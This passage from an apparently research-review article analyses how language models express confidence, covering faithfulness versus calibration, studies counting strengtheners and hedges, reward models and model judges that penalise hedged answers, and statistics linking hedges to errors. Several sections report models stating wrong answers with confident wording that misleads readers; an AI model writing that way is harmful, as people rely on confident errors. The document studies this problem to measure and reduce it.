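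The targets also differ, and averages of confidence tend to be less noisy because each answer is either right or wrong, while its internal confidence can take many values. With ten uses of a marker, the standard error is about 14 points for an accuracy of 70%, but about 5 points for Qwen3-32B's confidence when it writes "likely" on PopQA. Noise can't fully explain the gap between the two studies' results, since the earlier correlation stayed at 0.21 for markers with at least 100 uses. Most of the models and datasets also differed, so the two studies can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from using confidence instead of accuracy.

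### A model that is consistently wrong

As noted earlier, a model that flatly gives the same wrong answer every time is perfectly faithful. The table compares it with two other cases, using decisiveness as the stated probability for the Brier score, where lower is better:

| Answer | Confidence | Decisiveness | Faithfulness | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong every time, stated flatly | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
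| Wrong every time, hedged | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Right 6 times in 10, right answer stated flatly | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.00 |

The answer most faithful to a model's internal confidence can also be the most misleading. In an example from Liu and Cohan, Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, but its repeated answers agreed completely. The hedge is a mistake by the standard of faithfulness, whether or not he was born there.

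Defenders of faithfulness reply that honesty and accuracy are separate goals. Someone who sincerely believes something false is mistaken but not lying, and Yona and colleagues want models to be truthful about their internal states in this sense. Eikema and colleagues similarly argue that initial training, or later improvements such as letting the model look things up, should make its answers correct, and that the model should hedge to express whatever uncertainty remains. They acknowledge that a faithful model can still be "confidently wrong".

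This is a reasonable division for a developer, because the two problems need different solutions. For any group of answers, the average decisiveness, average confidence and accuracy are related by

|decisiveness − accuracy| ≤ |decisiveness − confidence| + |confidence − accuracy|

If a model's wording is within 0.1 of its confidence, but its confidence is 0.3 above its accuracy, a reader who trusts the wording will overestimate the model's accuracy by 0.2 to 0.4. Better hedging could make the wording match the confidence exactly, but the reader would still be off by 0.3.

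Readers need a model's hedges to match its accuracy, so a good faithfulness score is not enough to show that the hedges are safe to rely on. Improving faithfulness also may not improve the calibration of the model's internal confidence, or the reverse. In *MetaFaith*, datasets and prompts with higher cMFG tended to have higher (worse) Brier scores for internal confidence. The correlation was positive for all 16 models, though below 0.25 for seven of them.

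Researchers who have marked a model's answers right or wrong can measure the problem directly by finding what share of the claims that all 20 extra answers agreed on were false. If 15% were false, a perfectly faithful model would still state all of these claims without hedging, and a reader could not tell the false ones from the true ones.

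## Whether models overuse confident wording

A model overuses confident wording when its answers with strengtheners are wrong more often than readers expect. In Mosteller and Youtz's collection of surveys, respondents put "certain" at 95% on average, so an error rate well above 5% is too high for the strongest markers. A high count of strengtheners doesn't by itself show overconfidence, because a model that is right 96% of the time when it writes "I'm certain" can reasonably write it in most of its answers.

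These two invented models show why the count isn't enough:

| Model | Answers with strengtheners | Wrong among those | Confident and wrong, as a share of all answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 4% | 3.2% |
| B | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |

Model A's users see confidently worded errors slightly more often, but only model B's strengtheners are misleading. How useful B's strengtheners are also depends on its overall error rate. If B is wrong half the time whatever its wording, its strengtheners carry no information. If it is wrong 80% of the time overall, they are overconfident but still useful.

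### Nine models from 2023

The best-known count is by Zhou and colleagues, who collected answers between June and November 2023. They tested three OpenAI models (text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4), three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, and Anthropic's Claude 1, Claude 2 and Claude Instant. They used 284 four-option questions from MMLU, covering 57 subjects, and asked each model every question with 49 different prompts, for a total of 125,244 queries.

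| The prompt asks for | Prompts | Any marker | Strengtheners | Hedges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only an answer | 1 | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| Reasoning | 8 | 16% | 3% | 3% |
| Confidence | 24 | 71% | 24% | 15% |
| Reasoning and confidence | 16 | 57% | 24% | 20% |
| Average of all prompts except the first | 48 | 57% | 20% | 14% |

The first column of percentages is larger than the other two combined, probably because it includes in-between phrases such as "I'm fairly certain". For the basic prompt, the share of marked answers is 5% in the published text and 6% in the table. The 0% in the same row refers only to strengtheners and is rounded, so at most 12 of that prompt's 2,556 answers contained one.

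These models hardly used strengtheners when nobody asked about confidence, and with the prompts that asked only for reasoning, strengtheners and hedges were equally common. The imbalance appeared when the prompt requested a marker, but even then only six of the nine models used significantly more strengtheners than hedges. Claude 2 was more balanced, while LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant used more hedges. Raising the temperature to its maximum did not remove the overall preference for strengtheners.

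The stronger evidence of overconfidence is that only 53% of answers with strengtheners were right, compared with 32% of answers with hedges and the 25% expected from guessing. The most common strengthener was "I am confident", with 4,585 uses, and "confident" corresponds to 90% in Duan and colleagues' table of human ratings. By that standard, answers with strengtheners were overconfident by about 37 points.

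Zhou and colleagues also report that 17% of all wrong answers included a strengthener. Together with the other figures, this implies that roughly 45% of all answers were right, which gives an approximate picture of how the markers were distributed:

| Marker | Share of right answers | Share of wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strengthener | 24% | 17% |
| Hedge | 10% | 17% |

Wrong answers came with strengtheners (words like "certain") about as often as with hedges. Strengtheners were more common on right answers, so they were some evidence that an answer was right, but far too weak to justify such confident wording.

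Some of these errors may come from the prompts, since the 16 that asked for both reasoning and confidence each leaned toward certainty or doubt. The 24 prompts that asked only for confidence were neutral, and strengtheners still outnumbered hedges by 24% to 15%, so the prompts' wording doesn't fully explain the imbalance in the counts. However, the 53% accuracy combines all the prompts, and accuracy for the neutral ones alone might have been higher.

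Multiple-choice exams are also an unusual setting. Users who ask about a medical symptom or a historical date don't supply four options, and they rarely ask for "a hedge or a booster". About 95% of the answers to the basic prompt were plain, and this result is more relevant to ordinary use because readers rely on plain answers almost as much as on answers with strengtheners.

### Other languages and later models

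Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, ran a similar test in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They tested GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all from 2024, on 7,494 MMLU questions in each language. Every prompt included ten sample answers, five expressing certainty and five uncertainty. Crowdworkers had supplied the expressions in each language.

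Three annotators per language rated how confident GPT-4o's phrases sounded, from 1 to 7. Ratings of 6 and 7 counted as strong, 3 to 5 as moderate, and 1 and 2 as weak. Agreement between annotators was only fair to moderate, with kappa ranging from 0.26 in Mandarin to 0.45 in English. For the Llama models, the researchers trained classifiers on these ratings, and the classifiers matched the human labels about 78% of the time.

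The paper describes its "overconfidence rate" in words as the share of all responses that are both strong and wrong, but its formula and table use the share of strong responses that are wrong. Here are those rates next to each model's error rate across all its answers, calculated from the accuracies in the paper:

| Language | GPT-4o, all | GPT-4o, strong | Llama 70B, all | Llama 70B, strong | Llama 8B, all | Llama 8B, strong |
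| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 19.0% | 11.3% | 33.3% | 35.6% | 40.6% | 38.0% |
| French | 23.7% | 16.0% | 42.5% | 42.8% | 62.8% | 62.7% |
| German | 22.2% | 15.4% | 65.5% | 66.4% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| Japanese | 22.9% | 14.9% | 54.1% | 53.1% | 68.7% | 69.6% |

GPT-4o was wrong 7 to 8 percentage points less often when it used a strong marker. Its error rate of 11% in English is still about twice what readers expect from "certain", but far below the 2023 figure of 47%. The two Llama models were wrong about as often with strong markers as without them, so the markers gave readers almost no help in judging whether an answer was correct.

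Rathi and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is worse in every language other than English. The rates are higher, but this seems to be because the model makes more errors overall in those languages. GPT-4o's error rate with strong markers is 4.7 points higher in French than in English, and its overall error rate is 4.6 points higher. The other languages show much the same pattern. The model made more mistakes outside English and didn't become correspondingly more careful with its strongest words. Liu, Zong and colleagues found the same thing when they tested models on harder subjects.

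The German results for Llama look suspect. Llama 3.1 officially supports German but not Japanese or Mandarin, yet both sizes did worst in German. The smaller model got 23% right, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. A problem with the machine translation or the answer format seems more likely than the models being this bad at German, so these two rates deserve little weight.

GPT-4o sounded sure much more often in some languages than in others. Strong markers made up 42% of its responses in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin, while weak markers made up 59% in Japanese. Accuracy can't explain this, because the model got 78% of the questions right in German and 77% in Japanese. The pattern matches linguists' reports that Japanese speakers use "I think" and "maybe" more routinely. It could also come from the sample answers, which contained expressions that crowdworkers in each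 language had proposed.

The share of strong responses affects how often a user sees a confident error. Multiplying that share by the error rate among strong responses shows that confident errors make up about 5% of all GPT-4o's answers in English, 8% in German and 14% in Mandarin. A Mandarin speaker would see almost three times as many confident errors as an English speaker, although the error rates among strong responses (18% in Mandarin) differ much less.

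More hedging in Japanese may not make users safer, because Japanese readers may not treat hedges as English readers do. The researchers showed 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese the beginnings of replies to hard geography questions, in English and in their other language. The Japanese speakers relied on replies with any marker of confidence or uncertainty, even a weak one, more often in Japanese than in English. They relied on replies with strong markers 79% of the time in Japanese, compared with an English average of 66%.

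Rathi and colleagues multiply this reliance by the overconfidence rate and call the product "overreliance risk". For GPT-4o, the risk per strong response is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. Strong responses are relatively rare in Japanese, at most 41% of the total, so the risk across all answers is at most 4.8%, compared with 3.1% in English and 5.1% in German. These figures omit wrong answers that readers accept despite a hedge, and Japanese would probably look worse on those. The calculation also combines reliance measured on geography questions with errors measured on exam questions, so it is better for comparing languages than for predicting how often users will be misled.

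Neither of these studies covers a model released in 2025 or 2026, so they don't show how often the current leading models attach strengtheners to wrong answers. Liu and Cohan, whose tests included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, counted hedges per sentence for three models, with and without the instruction to use only one, to check that the instruction wasn't artificial. Their count doesn't measure how often strengtheners accompany errors. Tao and colleagues found poor ECE for GPT-5 mini on short factual questions. This is more relevant, because the questions were so hard that the wording was probably too confident rather than too cautious, but it covers only one small model on one dataset.

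The 2023 rates are a poor substitute for new measurements. Suppose a newer model gets 90% of the exam questions right and uses strengtheners in 20% of its answers. For 47% of the answers with strengtheners to be wrong, 94% of all its errors would have to carry one. Better accuracy alone would therefore push down the error rate among these answers, even if the model were no better at choosing when to sound confident. It could easily still use strengtheners in many wrong answers on questions hard enough to produce many errors.

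### Whether people prefer confident text

One proposed cause of overconfident wording is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer confident answers, the language model might learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.

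Zhou and colleagues looked for this preference in four public datasets of paired answers, including OpenAI's comparisons of web-based answers and summaries and Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" data. They searched the chosen and rejected texts for markers:

| Marker | In chosen texts | In rejected texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strengtheners | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Strengtheners and hedges were both slightly more common in rejected texts. In paired comparisons, annotators chose plain texts, which had neither, 9% more often than strengthened texts and 9% more often than hedged ones. They chose strengthened texts 8% more often than hedged ones. The annotators therefore did not generally prefer confident wording, although they preferred it to hedging.

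Annotators may reject hedged texts more often because of their content, not their wording. The two texts in each pair differ in more than their markers, and a writer who hedges may know less and write a worse answer. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, so its labels may not show what people prefer.

A reward model trained on these datasets showed a much clearer pattern. Zhou and colleagues used one from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, to score replies to "What is the capital of X?" that began in different ways, such as "I think it's". Plain replies averaged 4.03, replies with strengtheners 0.82 and those with hedges −1.86.

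Reward models usually convert a difference in scores into the chance that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If these scores follow the usual convention, a reply with the average "plain" score would have a 96% chance of beating one with the average "strengthener" score. A strengthener would beat a hedge 93% or 94% of the time. These preferences are far stronger than the annotators', probably because the replies about capitals were nearly identical apart from their openings, while the texts that annotators compared differed in many other ways.

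The ranking fits both parts of the 2023 usage study. A model that learns from these scores should mostly give plain answers, as the nine models did with the basic prompt. When a prompt requires a marker, the model should use a strengthener, which scores higher than a hedge. This match doesn't show that reward scores caused the pattern, though, since none of the nine models was trained with OpenAssistant's reward model.

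### Testing the same answer with and without a hedge

Researchers can separate the effect of wording from that of content by adding a hedge or strengthener to an answer and changing nothing else. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) did this for language models that judge other models' answers. GPT-4o inserted the 20 most common strengtheners and the 20 most common hedges from the 2023 usage study, in proportion to their frequency, and people checked and corrected the results.

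In the first test, the judge saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and had to say whether the model's answer was correct. A hedge shouldn't matter here, because the judge only has to compare the content with the reference. The table shows how often each judge accepted 844 answers by GPT-4 that people had marked correct:

| Judge | Plain | With strengthener | With hedge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
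| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Four of the five judges marked down hedged answers, two of them severely. The fifth, GPT-4 Turbo, was slightly more generous to hedged answers. Hedging made the other four look better at catching wrong answers, because they rejected more answers when hedges were added, whether the answers were right or wrong. Llama 3 8B correctly rejected 47% of the wrong answers when they were plain and 87% when they were hedged.

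The choice of hedges explains some of this. "I cannot provide a definitive answer" accounts for about 10% of the uses of the top 20 hedges, and a judge may reasonably treat "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but it's Nouakchott" as a refusal. If GPT-4o rejected all such answers and nothing else changed, its acceptance rate would fall by about 9 points. It fell by 19, so something else must explain the rest. Llama 3 8B's rate fell by 47 points, far more than one phrase could cause.

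In the second test, judges had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction. When both responses were plain, GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3% of the time. This fell to 88.3% when only the correct response had a hedge and rose to 96.2% when only the incorrect one did. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 77.0%, 46.8% and 94.1%. It therefore chose the wrong response more often than not when only the correct one had a hedge. GPT-4 Turbo, the exception in the first test, lost 6.6 points in this one.

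Strengtheners also counted against a response, though less than hedges did. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 90.9% when only the correct response contained a strengthener. Judges therefore generally ranked plain text first, strengtheners second and hedges last, the same order as OpenAssistant's reward model.

Human graders showed almost no such effect. Nine people, three for each version, graded 100 of the answers against the reference. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% with strengtheners and 87.0% with hedges. With so few answers, a difference of several points could go unnoticed, but one as large as GPT-4o's 19 points would probably have shown up. This is compatible with the slight preference in the RLHF datasets. The graders had the right answer in front of them and could ignore the wording, while an annotator comparing two unverified answers may use it as a clue to which is better.

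Bias in judges can also distort comparisons between models. In another test, Llama 3 70B, acting as the judge, preferred GPT-4o's responses to those of GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. This fell to 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses. They added the hedges regardless of how sure GPT-4o was, so the result doesn't show that the judge penalizes honest uncertainty. A response that expresses doubt about something simple and correct is also a little worse.

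### When a hedge should earn a better score

A fairer test is whether a hedge improves a wrong answer's score. *One Bias After Another* (2026) says an unbiased reward model should rank correct direct answers first, then correct hedged ones, then incorrect hedged ones, and incorrect direct ones last. The Brier score also ranks correct direct answers first and incorrect direct ones last.

The last comparison matters most for training. Suppose a model has a probability p of being right, a hedge on a wrong answer earns g points compared with a plain wrong answer, and a hedge on a right answer costs c points. Hedging pays on average if

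(1 − p) × g > p × c

which means that p must be below g / (g + c). With g and c equal, the model should hedge whenever it is less than 50% likely to be right. If g is negative, the reward model prefers even wrong answers without a hedge, and hedging never pays, however unsure the model is.

Every reward model tested significantly preferred direct wrong answers, so g was negative. Accuracy in picking the correct answer also fell by 22.6% on average when that answer expressed uncertainty. The bias that Zhou and colleagues found in one reward model therefore persists in reward models tested in 2026, this time in an experiment that controlled for whether the answer was right.

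The researchers then found a direction in each reward model's internal representations that corresponded to expressed uncertainty, and used it to correct the scores. After the correction, the models preferred direct answers when they had originally ranked the correct answer first, and hedged answers when they hadn't. A blanket bonus for hedges couldn't produce this pattern, because it would help hedged answers in both cases.

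Language models also penalize hedging by people. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models scored answers from job interviews, giving hedged answers an average of 2.610 and confident ones 3.276. Every model scored hedged answers lower, but the size of the gap varied. Three methods of reducing the bias narrowed the gap overall, although it stayed the same or widened for some models.

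### From preferences to training

These tests show what judges and reward models prefer. To show that the preference changes how a language model writes, researchers have to compare models before and after training. Zhou and colleagues compared three GPT-3 models: davinci (the base model), text-davinci-002 (supervised training on example answers), and text-davinci-003 (trained with RLHF). They also compared LLaMA-2 base models with their chat versions.

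The base and supervised models used more hedges than strengtheners. The RLHF models used more strengtheners, except for the chat version of LLaMA-2 7B, which used more hedges. This mostly fits the idea that RLHF introduced the imbalance, but it doesn't isolate the cause. The LLaMA-2 chat models had received both supervised training and RLHF, so comparing them with the base models can't separate the two effects. Only the GPT-3 family had a separate model for each stage, and OpenAI may have changed other things between releases. The examples used in supervised training could also affect the wording, which is one reason Ulmer and colleagues counted the markers in such data.

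A direct test would train two copies of one supervised model on the same prompts, one with an ordinary reward model and the other with a version corrected for its bias against hedges. Researchers could ask both copies new questions without mentioning confidence, and count how many right and wrong answers contain strengtheners, hedges or neither. If the bias causes overconfident wording, the second copy should hedge more of its wrong answers than the first does, and hedge its right answers less often than its wrong ones. If it hedged more on right and wrong answers alike, that would show that the reward affects the wording, but the hedges wouldn't be any more useful to a reader.

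## Whether hedged answers are less accurate

Hedged answers tend to be wrong more often than other answers. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2023) found that 32% of the hedged answers they collected were right, compared with 53% of those with strengtheners. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in five newer open-weight models that they had not asked about confidence. The models' hedged answers were right 36% of the time, compared with 60% for their other answers.

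A model that hedged more on hard questions would be less accurate when it hedged, even if it hedged no more often on its wrong answers to those questions than on its right ones. The gap in accuracy between hedged and unhedged answers therefore doesn't show that the model can detect, even imperfectly, when a particular answer is wrong.

### How difficulty can produce the gap

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones:

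| Questions | Plain answers right | Hedged answers right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 81 of 90 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Hard | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All | 89 of 110 (81%) | 41 of 90 (46%) |

Across all the questions, plain answers are right far more often than hedged ones. But within the easy questions, and within the hard ones, hedged and plain answers are equally accurate. The whole gap arises because the model hedges 80% of its answers to hard questions and only 10% of its answers to easy ones.

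This hedge still helps a reader who can't tell which questions are hard. If that reader knows only that the model is right 65% of the time, they would give every answer a 65% chance of being right, for a Brier score of 0.228. Giving plain answers 81% and hedged ones 46% improves the score to 0.197. A reader who can judge difficulty would give answers to easy questions 90% and answers to hard ones 40%, for a score of 0.165. Using the hedge too would not improve that score.

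Many readers probably can't judge how hard a question is. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and judging difficulty may not be much easier for them. But the pooled figures also depend on the mix of questions. If someone asks this model only hard questions, its plain answers will be right 40% of the time, compared with 81% overall. This matters for a chatbot that handles a single specialist subject.

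Differences in difficulty between subjects can also hide a link between hedging and errors. If developers train a model to be cautious about medicine, it might hedge most of its medical answers even though they are usually right. Pooling them with answers on other subjects would then make hedged answers look no less accurate than plain ones, even if the hedged medical answers were wrong more often than the plain medical ones.

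### Yule's Y

Yule's Y measures the association between two yes/no properties, such as whether an answer has a hedge and whether it is right:

Y = (√(ad) − √(bc)) / (√(ad) + √(bc))

Here a is the number of plain right answers, b plain wrong, c hedged right and d hedged wrong. A positive value means that hedged answers are wrong more often, 0 means no association, and a negative value means that hedged answers are right more often. For all 200 answers in the example,

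Y = (√(89 × 49) − √(21 × 41)) / (√(89 × 49) + √(21 × 41)) = (66.04 − 29.34) / (66.04 + 29.34) = 0.38

For the easy questions, ad and bc are both 81, and for the hard ones both are 384, so Y is 0 in each group.

Computing Y requires only a decision about which markers count as hedges, not a dictionary of probabilities. But one empty cell is enough to push Y to 1 or −1. Suppose a model answers 250 questions, 247 with a strengthener and 3 with a hedge. If 200 of the strengthened answers and none of the hedged ones are right, Y is a perfect 1, even though only 3 of the 50 wrong answers are hedged. The AUROC is 0.53, which describes this model's usefulness much better.

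Ulmer and colleagues used Y to compare strengtheners with hedges in the answers of six commercial models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each model 250 trivia questions in nine conversational settings. In the neutral setting the model just answered the questions, and in the other eight it also played a role, such as an employee trying to impress a boss, a suspect under interrogation or a citizen at an audience with a monarch. The prompt let the model state a percentage, use a marker or leave out any statement of confidence.

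Y ranged from a perfect match between markers and correctness to an inverse relationship, and it varied greatly between settings. Every setting used the same questions, so their difficulty can't explain this variation. Difficulty can still affect each value of Y, which is calculated from all 250 questions, so a high Y doesn't show that the model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones among equally difficult questions. Some extreme values may come from settings in which a model used very few hedges or very few strengtheners.

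A second test used 100 questions from each of several MMLU subject areas. Y again varied widely between subjects for the same model. Splitting the answers by subject removes the effect of differences in difficulty between subjects, but not within them. With only 100 questions per subject, few answers contain the rarer type of marker.

Such variation may arise partly because models pick up the wording typical of a kind of text. Ulmer and colleagues found that news articles, scientific papers, Reddit comments and books use quite different markers. Markers that were frequent in these texts also tended to be frequent in the models' answers, with rank correlations (Kendall's τ) of 0.33 to 0.53. A model that hedges because of the subject rather than its chance of being wrong would produce the kind of gap in the invented example.

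They also counted markers in 10,000 examples from each of four datasets that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. Strengtheners outnumbered hedges in Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, but not in Tülu 3. Neutral or ambiguous markers were the largest group in every dataset except Aya. The strengthener list includes "will", "should", "fact" and "principle", which often have nothing to do with confidence, and "likely", which van Nuenen and Sachdeva count as a hedge. These counts are therefore weak evidence that instruction data teaches models to sound sure.

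### Comparing answers to the same questions

Sadi and colleagues come closer to comparing hedged and unhedged answers at equal difficulty. They asked five models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions, each in a complete form and in a form that left out the main thing it referred to. For instance, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The instructions asked for accurate, concise answers and did not mention confidence.

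When the reference was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed. The counts in this table, which cover only the questions they tried to answer, follow from the percentages in the paper:

| Form of the question | Hedged answers wrong | Other answers wrong | Yule's Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 61 of 96 (64%) | 212 of 602 (35%) | 0.28 |
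| Reference missing | 67 of 104 (64%) | 178 of 367 (49%) | 0.16 |
| Both | 128 of 200 (64%) | 390 of 969 (40%) | 0.24 |

Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones in both forms. But when the questions became harder to answer, the extra errors were in the unhedged answers, whose error rate rose from 35% to 49%. A reader who trusted unhedged answers would therefore have been misled more often when the model had to guess what the question meant.

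To account for differences between questions, the researchers fitted a statistical model that gave each question and each language model its own baseline rate of hedging. After this adjustment, the odds of a hedge were 2.45 times as high for a wrong answer as for a right one (95% interval 1.53 to 3.93). This is only slightly lower than the ratio of 2.64 from the raw counts, which suggests that the hedges carried information about the answer as well as the question.

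This adjustment is probably incomplete. Each question received at most ten answers, two from each language model, so its baseline rate of hedging is very uncertain. The method therefore pulls the baselines toward the average, which leaves some of the differences between questions in the result. A stricter analysis would compare hedged and unhedged answers to the same question, using only questions that received both. The outputs and labels are public, so this analysis would need no new data.

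The link between hedging and error, if it holds, is weak. The AUROC was 0.56, and 75% of wrong answers had no hedge. Gemma 4 31B hedged the most, but 61% of its wrong answers were unhedged. Only 2% of wrong answers contained a strengthener, so strengtheners weren't the problem. Ulmer and colleagues cite a more extreme case from March 2025, when the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time and hedged 7.5% of its responses, so at most 11% of its wrong answers were hedged.

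How the researchers labelled the answers also affects these numbers. They grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements, so the unhedged answers include some mild hedges. The two raters at first agreed only moderately on the wording (kappa 0.50). After rereading the definitions and rescoring everything, they agreed perfectly on 359 answers, which is unusual for independent judgments of tone. The raters also marked the answers right or wrong, which could have influenced how they read borderline phrases.

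A study can also exaggerate the gap by counting non-answers as wrong answers. The raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong, including replies that began with "I'm not sure which team you're referring to". Sadi and colleagues reclassified 247 such requests and refusals as non-answers. If all of them had counted as hedged and wrong, the error rate for hedged answers would have been 84% instead of 64%.

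This study is too small to settle the question for a single field such as medicine. Its 28 clinical questions would yield about 40 hedged answers at the overall rate of hedging. With 40 answers, an error rate of 64% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Results on one kind of question can also differ sharply from the pooled results. For example, Duan and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.41 for GPT-4o on grade-school arithmetic.

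The cleanest test would be to ask one model the same question many times, at a setting where its answers vary. Suppose seven of its ten plain answers are right, but only three of its ten hedged ones. Because the question is the same each time, the hedge must carry information about the individual answer. Researchers would need to repeat this with many questions, and it would only work for those the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

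### Uncertain markers in the reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and markers of certainty in that reasoning can also be compared with accuracy. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a family of small models trained entirely on SYNTH, synthetic text that researchers at the AI company Pleias and several universities generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. SYNTH includes reasoning with special symbols for "certain" and "uncertain".

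The researchers asked each model what it knew about 500 subjects from those articles. Another language model split each answer into separate claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The researchers then sorted the answers by which kind of symbol was more common in the reasoning, leaving out ties. The table gives the average share of claims that Wikipedia supported:

| Model size | Mostly "certain" | Mostly "uncertain" |
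| --- | --- | --- |
| 56 million parameters | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 350 million | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 600 million | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 13 billion, about 1 billion active at a time | 0.50 | 0.41 |

In the three larger models, answers that followed uncertain reasoning were less accurate and contained 15% to 20% fewer claims. The smallest model's answers also contained fewer claims after uncertain reasoning, 10.6 on average instead of 11.7, but were no less accurate. The researchers suggest that models learn to say less when unsure before they learn when they are likely to be wrong. This is plausible, but it rests on a single small model.

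The lower scores after uncertain reasoning might reflect vaguer answers rather than more false claims. Claims that the article neither supports nor contradicts appear to count as failures, since the scores are close to the models' overall averages on that measure (32% to 46% for the larger three) and far below their precision on claims the article could settle (65% to 82%). About 6% of the extracted claims were remarks about the speaker, taken from the opening words of refusals. If refusals follow uncertain reasoning more often, these remarks would widen the gap, although *It's All Training* describes them as narrowing it.

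How well known a subject is could also explain much of the result. The training text included every section of the 10,000 most important articles, but only the opening summary of most others. It therefore contained much more about famous subjects. If the models used "uncertain" symbols mainly for less famous subjects, the symbols would predict accuracy just as the hedges do in the invented example. Comparing answers within each tier of articles would help separate the two explanations.

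Some evidence suggests that these models respond to how much they have read about a subject. The largest one declined to answer on 20% of subjects from its training articles and 67% of subjects from other articles. This behaviour is useful, whatever it shows about individual answers. But the researchers deliberately taught it by including the symbols and by making about a fifth of the training queries call for a refusal, correction or hedge. The result shows what small models can learn from such training and may not apply to a commercial chatbot's hedges.

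### Hedges that experimenters insert

Experimenters can also add a marker to the text themselves and see how the model responds. They use the same questions with every marker, so question difficulty can't explain differences between the responses. But this tests how a model responds to a hedge it is given, which may have little to do with when it produces one.

In the best-known early experiment, hedged answers were more accurate than confident ones, the opposite of the usual gap. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) followed trivia questions with one of 50 answer openings, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's...", and had GPT-3 complete the answer. Accuracy averaged 47% after hedges and 40% after strengtheners, which express certainty. Verbs that presuppose the truth of what follows, such as "realize", accounted for most of the loss. On questions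 about capital cities, accuracy was 14% after "We realize it's..." and 100% after many other openings.

Models were not generally more accurate after a hedge than with no added words. On one trivia set, GPT-3 was right 42% of the time after "I'm certain it's...", 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's...", and 63% with no added words. Most of the other models were also more accurate after hedges than after strengtheners (expressions of certainty), although the difference was only 3 points for GPT-4, and the smallest model was slightly more accurate after strengtheners.

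The three researchers looked for an explanation in the Pile, a large collection of training text. In its pages from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, phrases such as "I'm sure" were more than twice as common in questions as in answers. People asking for help often wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error." Phrases such as "It could be" were about twice as common in answers. GPT-3 may therefore have followed confident openings with the kind of text that confused people write. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it by changing the training text.

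In a more recent experiment, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026, *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*) inserted "possibly" or "certainly" into statements of fact, such as "Balach Marri certainly died in Afghanistan." They gave models several versions of each statement, one with the right answer and the others with wrong ones. They converted the probabilities a model assigned to the versions into confidences that added up to 1, and took the version with the highest confidence as the model's answer. They then measured calibration error with a variant of ECE that puts the same number of answers in every group.

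Adding "possibly" reduced the calibration error fairly consistently, while phrases like "I'm 0% confident that" had smaller and less predictable effects. The models were already overconfident, so any word that spread their confidence more evenly would have helped. In the 2023 experiment, hedges also made GPT-3 spread its probability more evenly over the alternatives to its first choice.

Kissling and colleagues suggest that larger models begin to adjust their confidence to words like "possibly". But "certainly" also reduced overconfidence in the instruction-trained versions of Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters. Because two words with opposite meanings both lowered these models' confidence, the improvement from "possibly" isn't good evidence that the models understood it.

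Adding hedges affects measured accuracy more directly when a language model does the grading, because GPT-4o and most of the other judges described earlier rejected correct answers more often when the answers were hedged.

Suppose that a model's plain and hedged answers are both right 60% of the time. Suppose also that GPT-4o grades them, accepting 92.7% of the right plain answers and 73.7% of the right hedged ones, as it did in that test, and rejecting every wrong answer. The measured accuracy would be about 56% for the plain answers and 44% for the hedged ones, a difference caused entirely by the grader. Ulmer and colleagues guarded against this by telling their grader to ignore expressions of confidence and also accepting any answer that matched the reference text closely enough. If a study uses only a language model for grading, the researchers should remove the hedges first or have people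 check a sample of the hedged answers that the model rejected.
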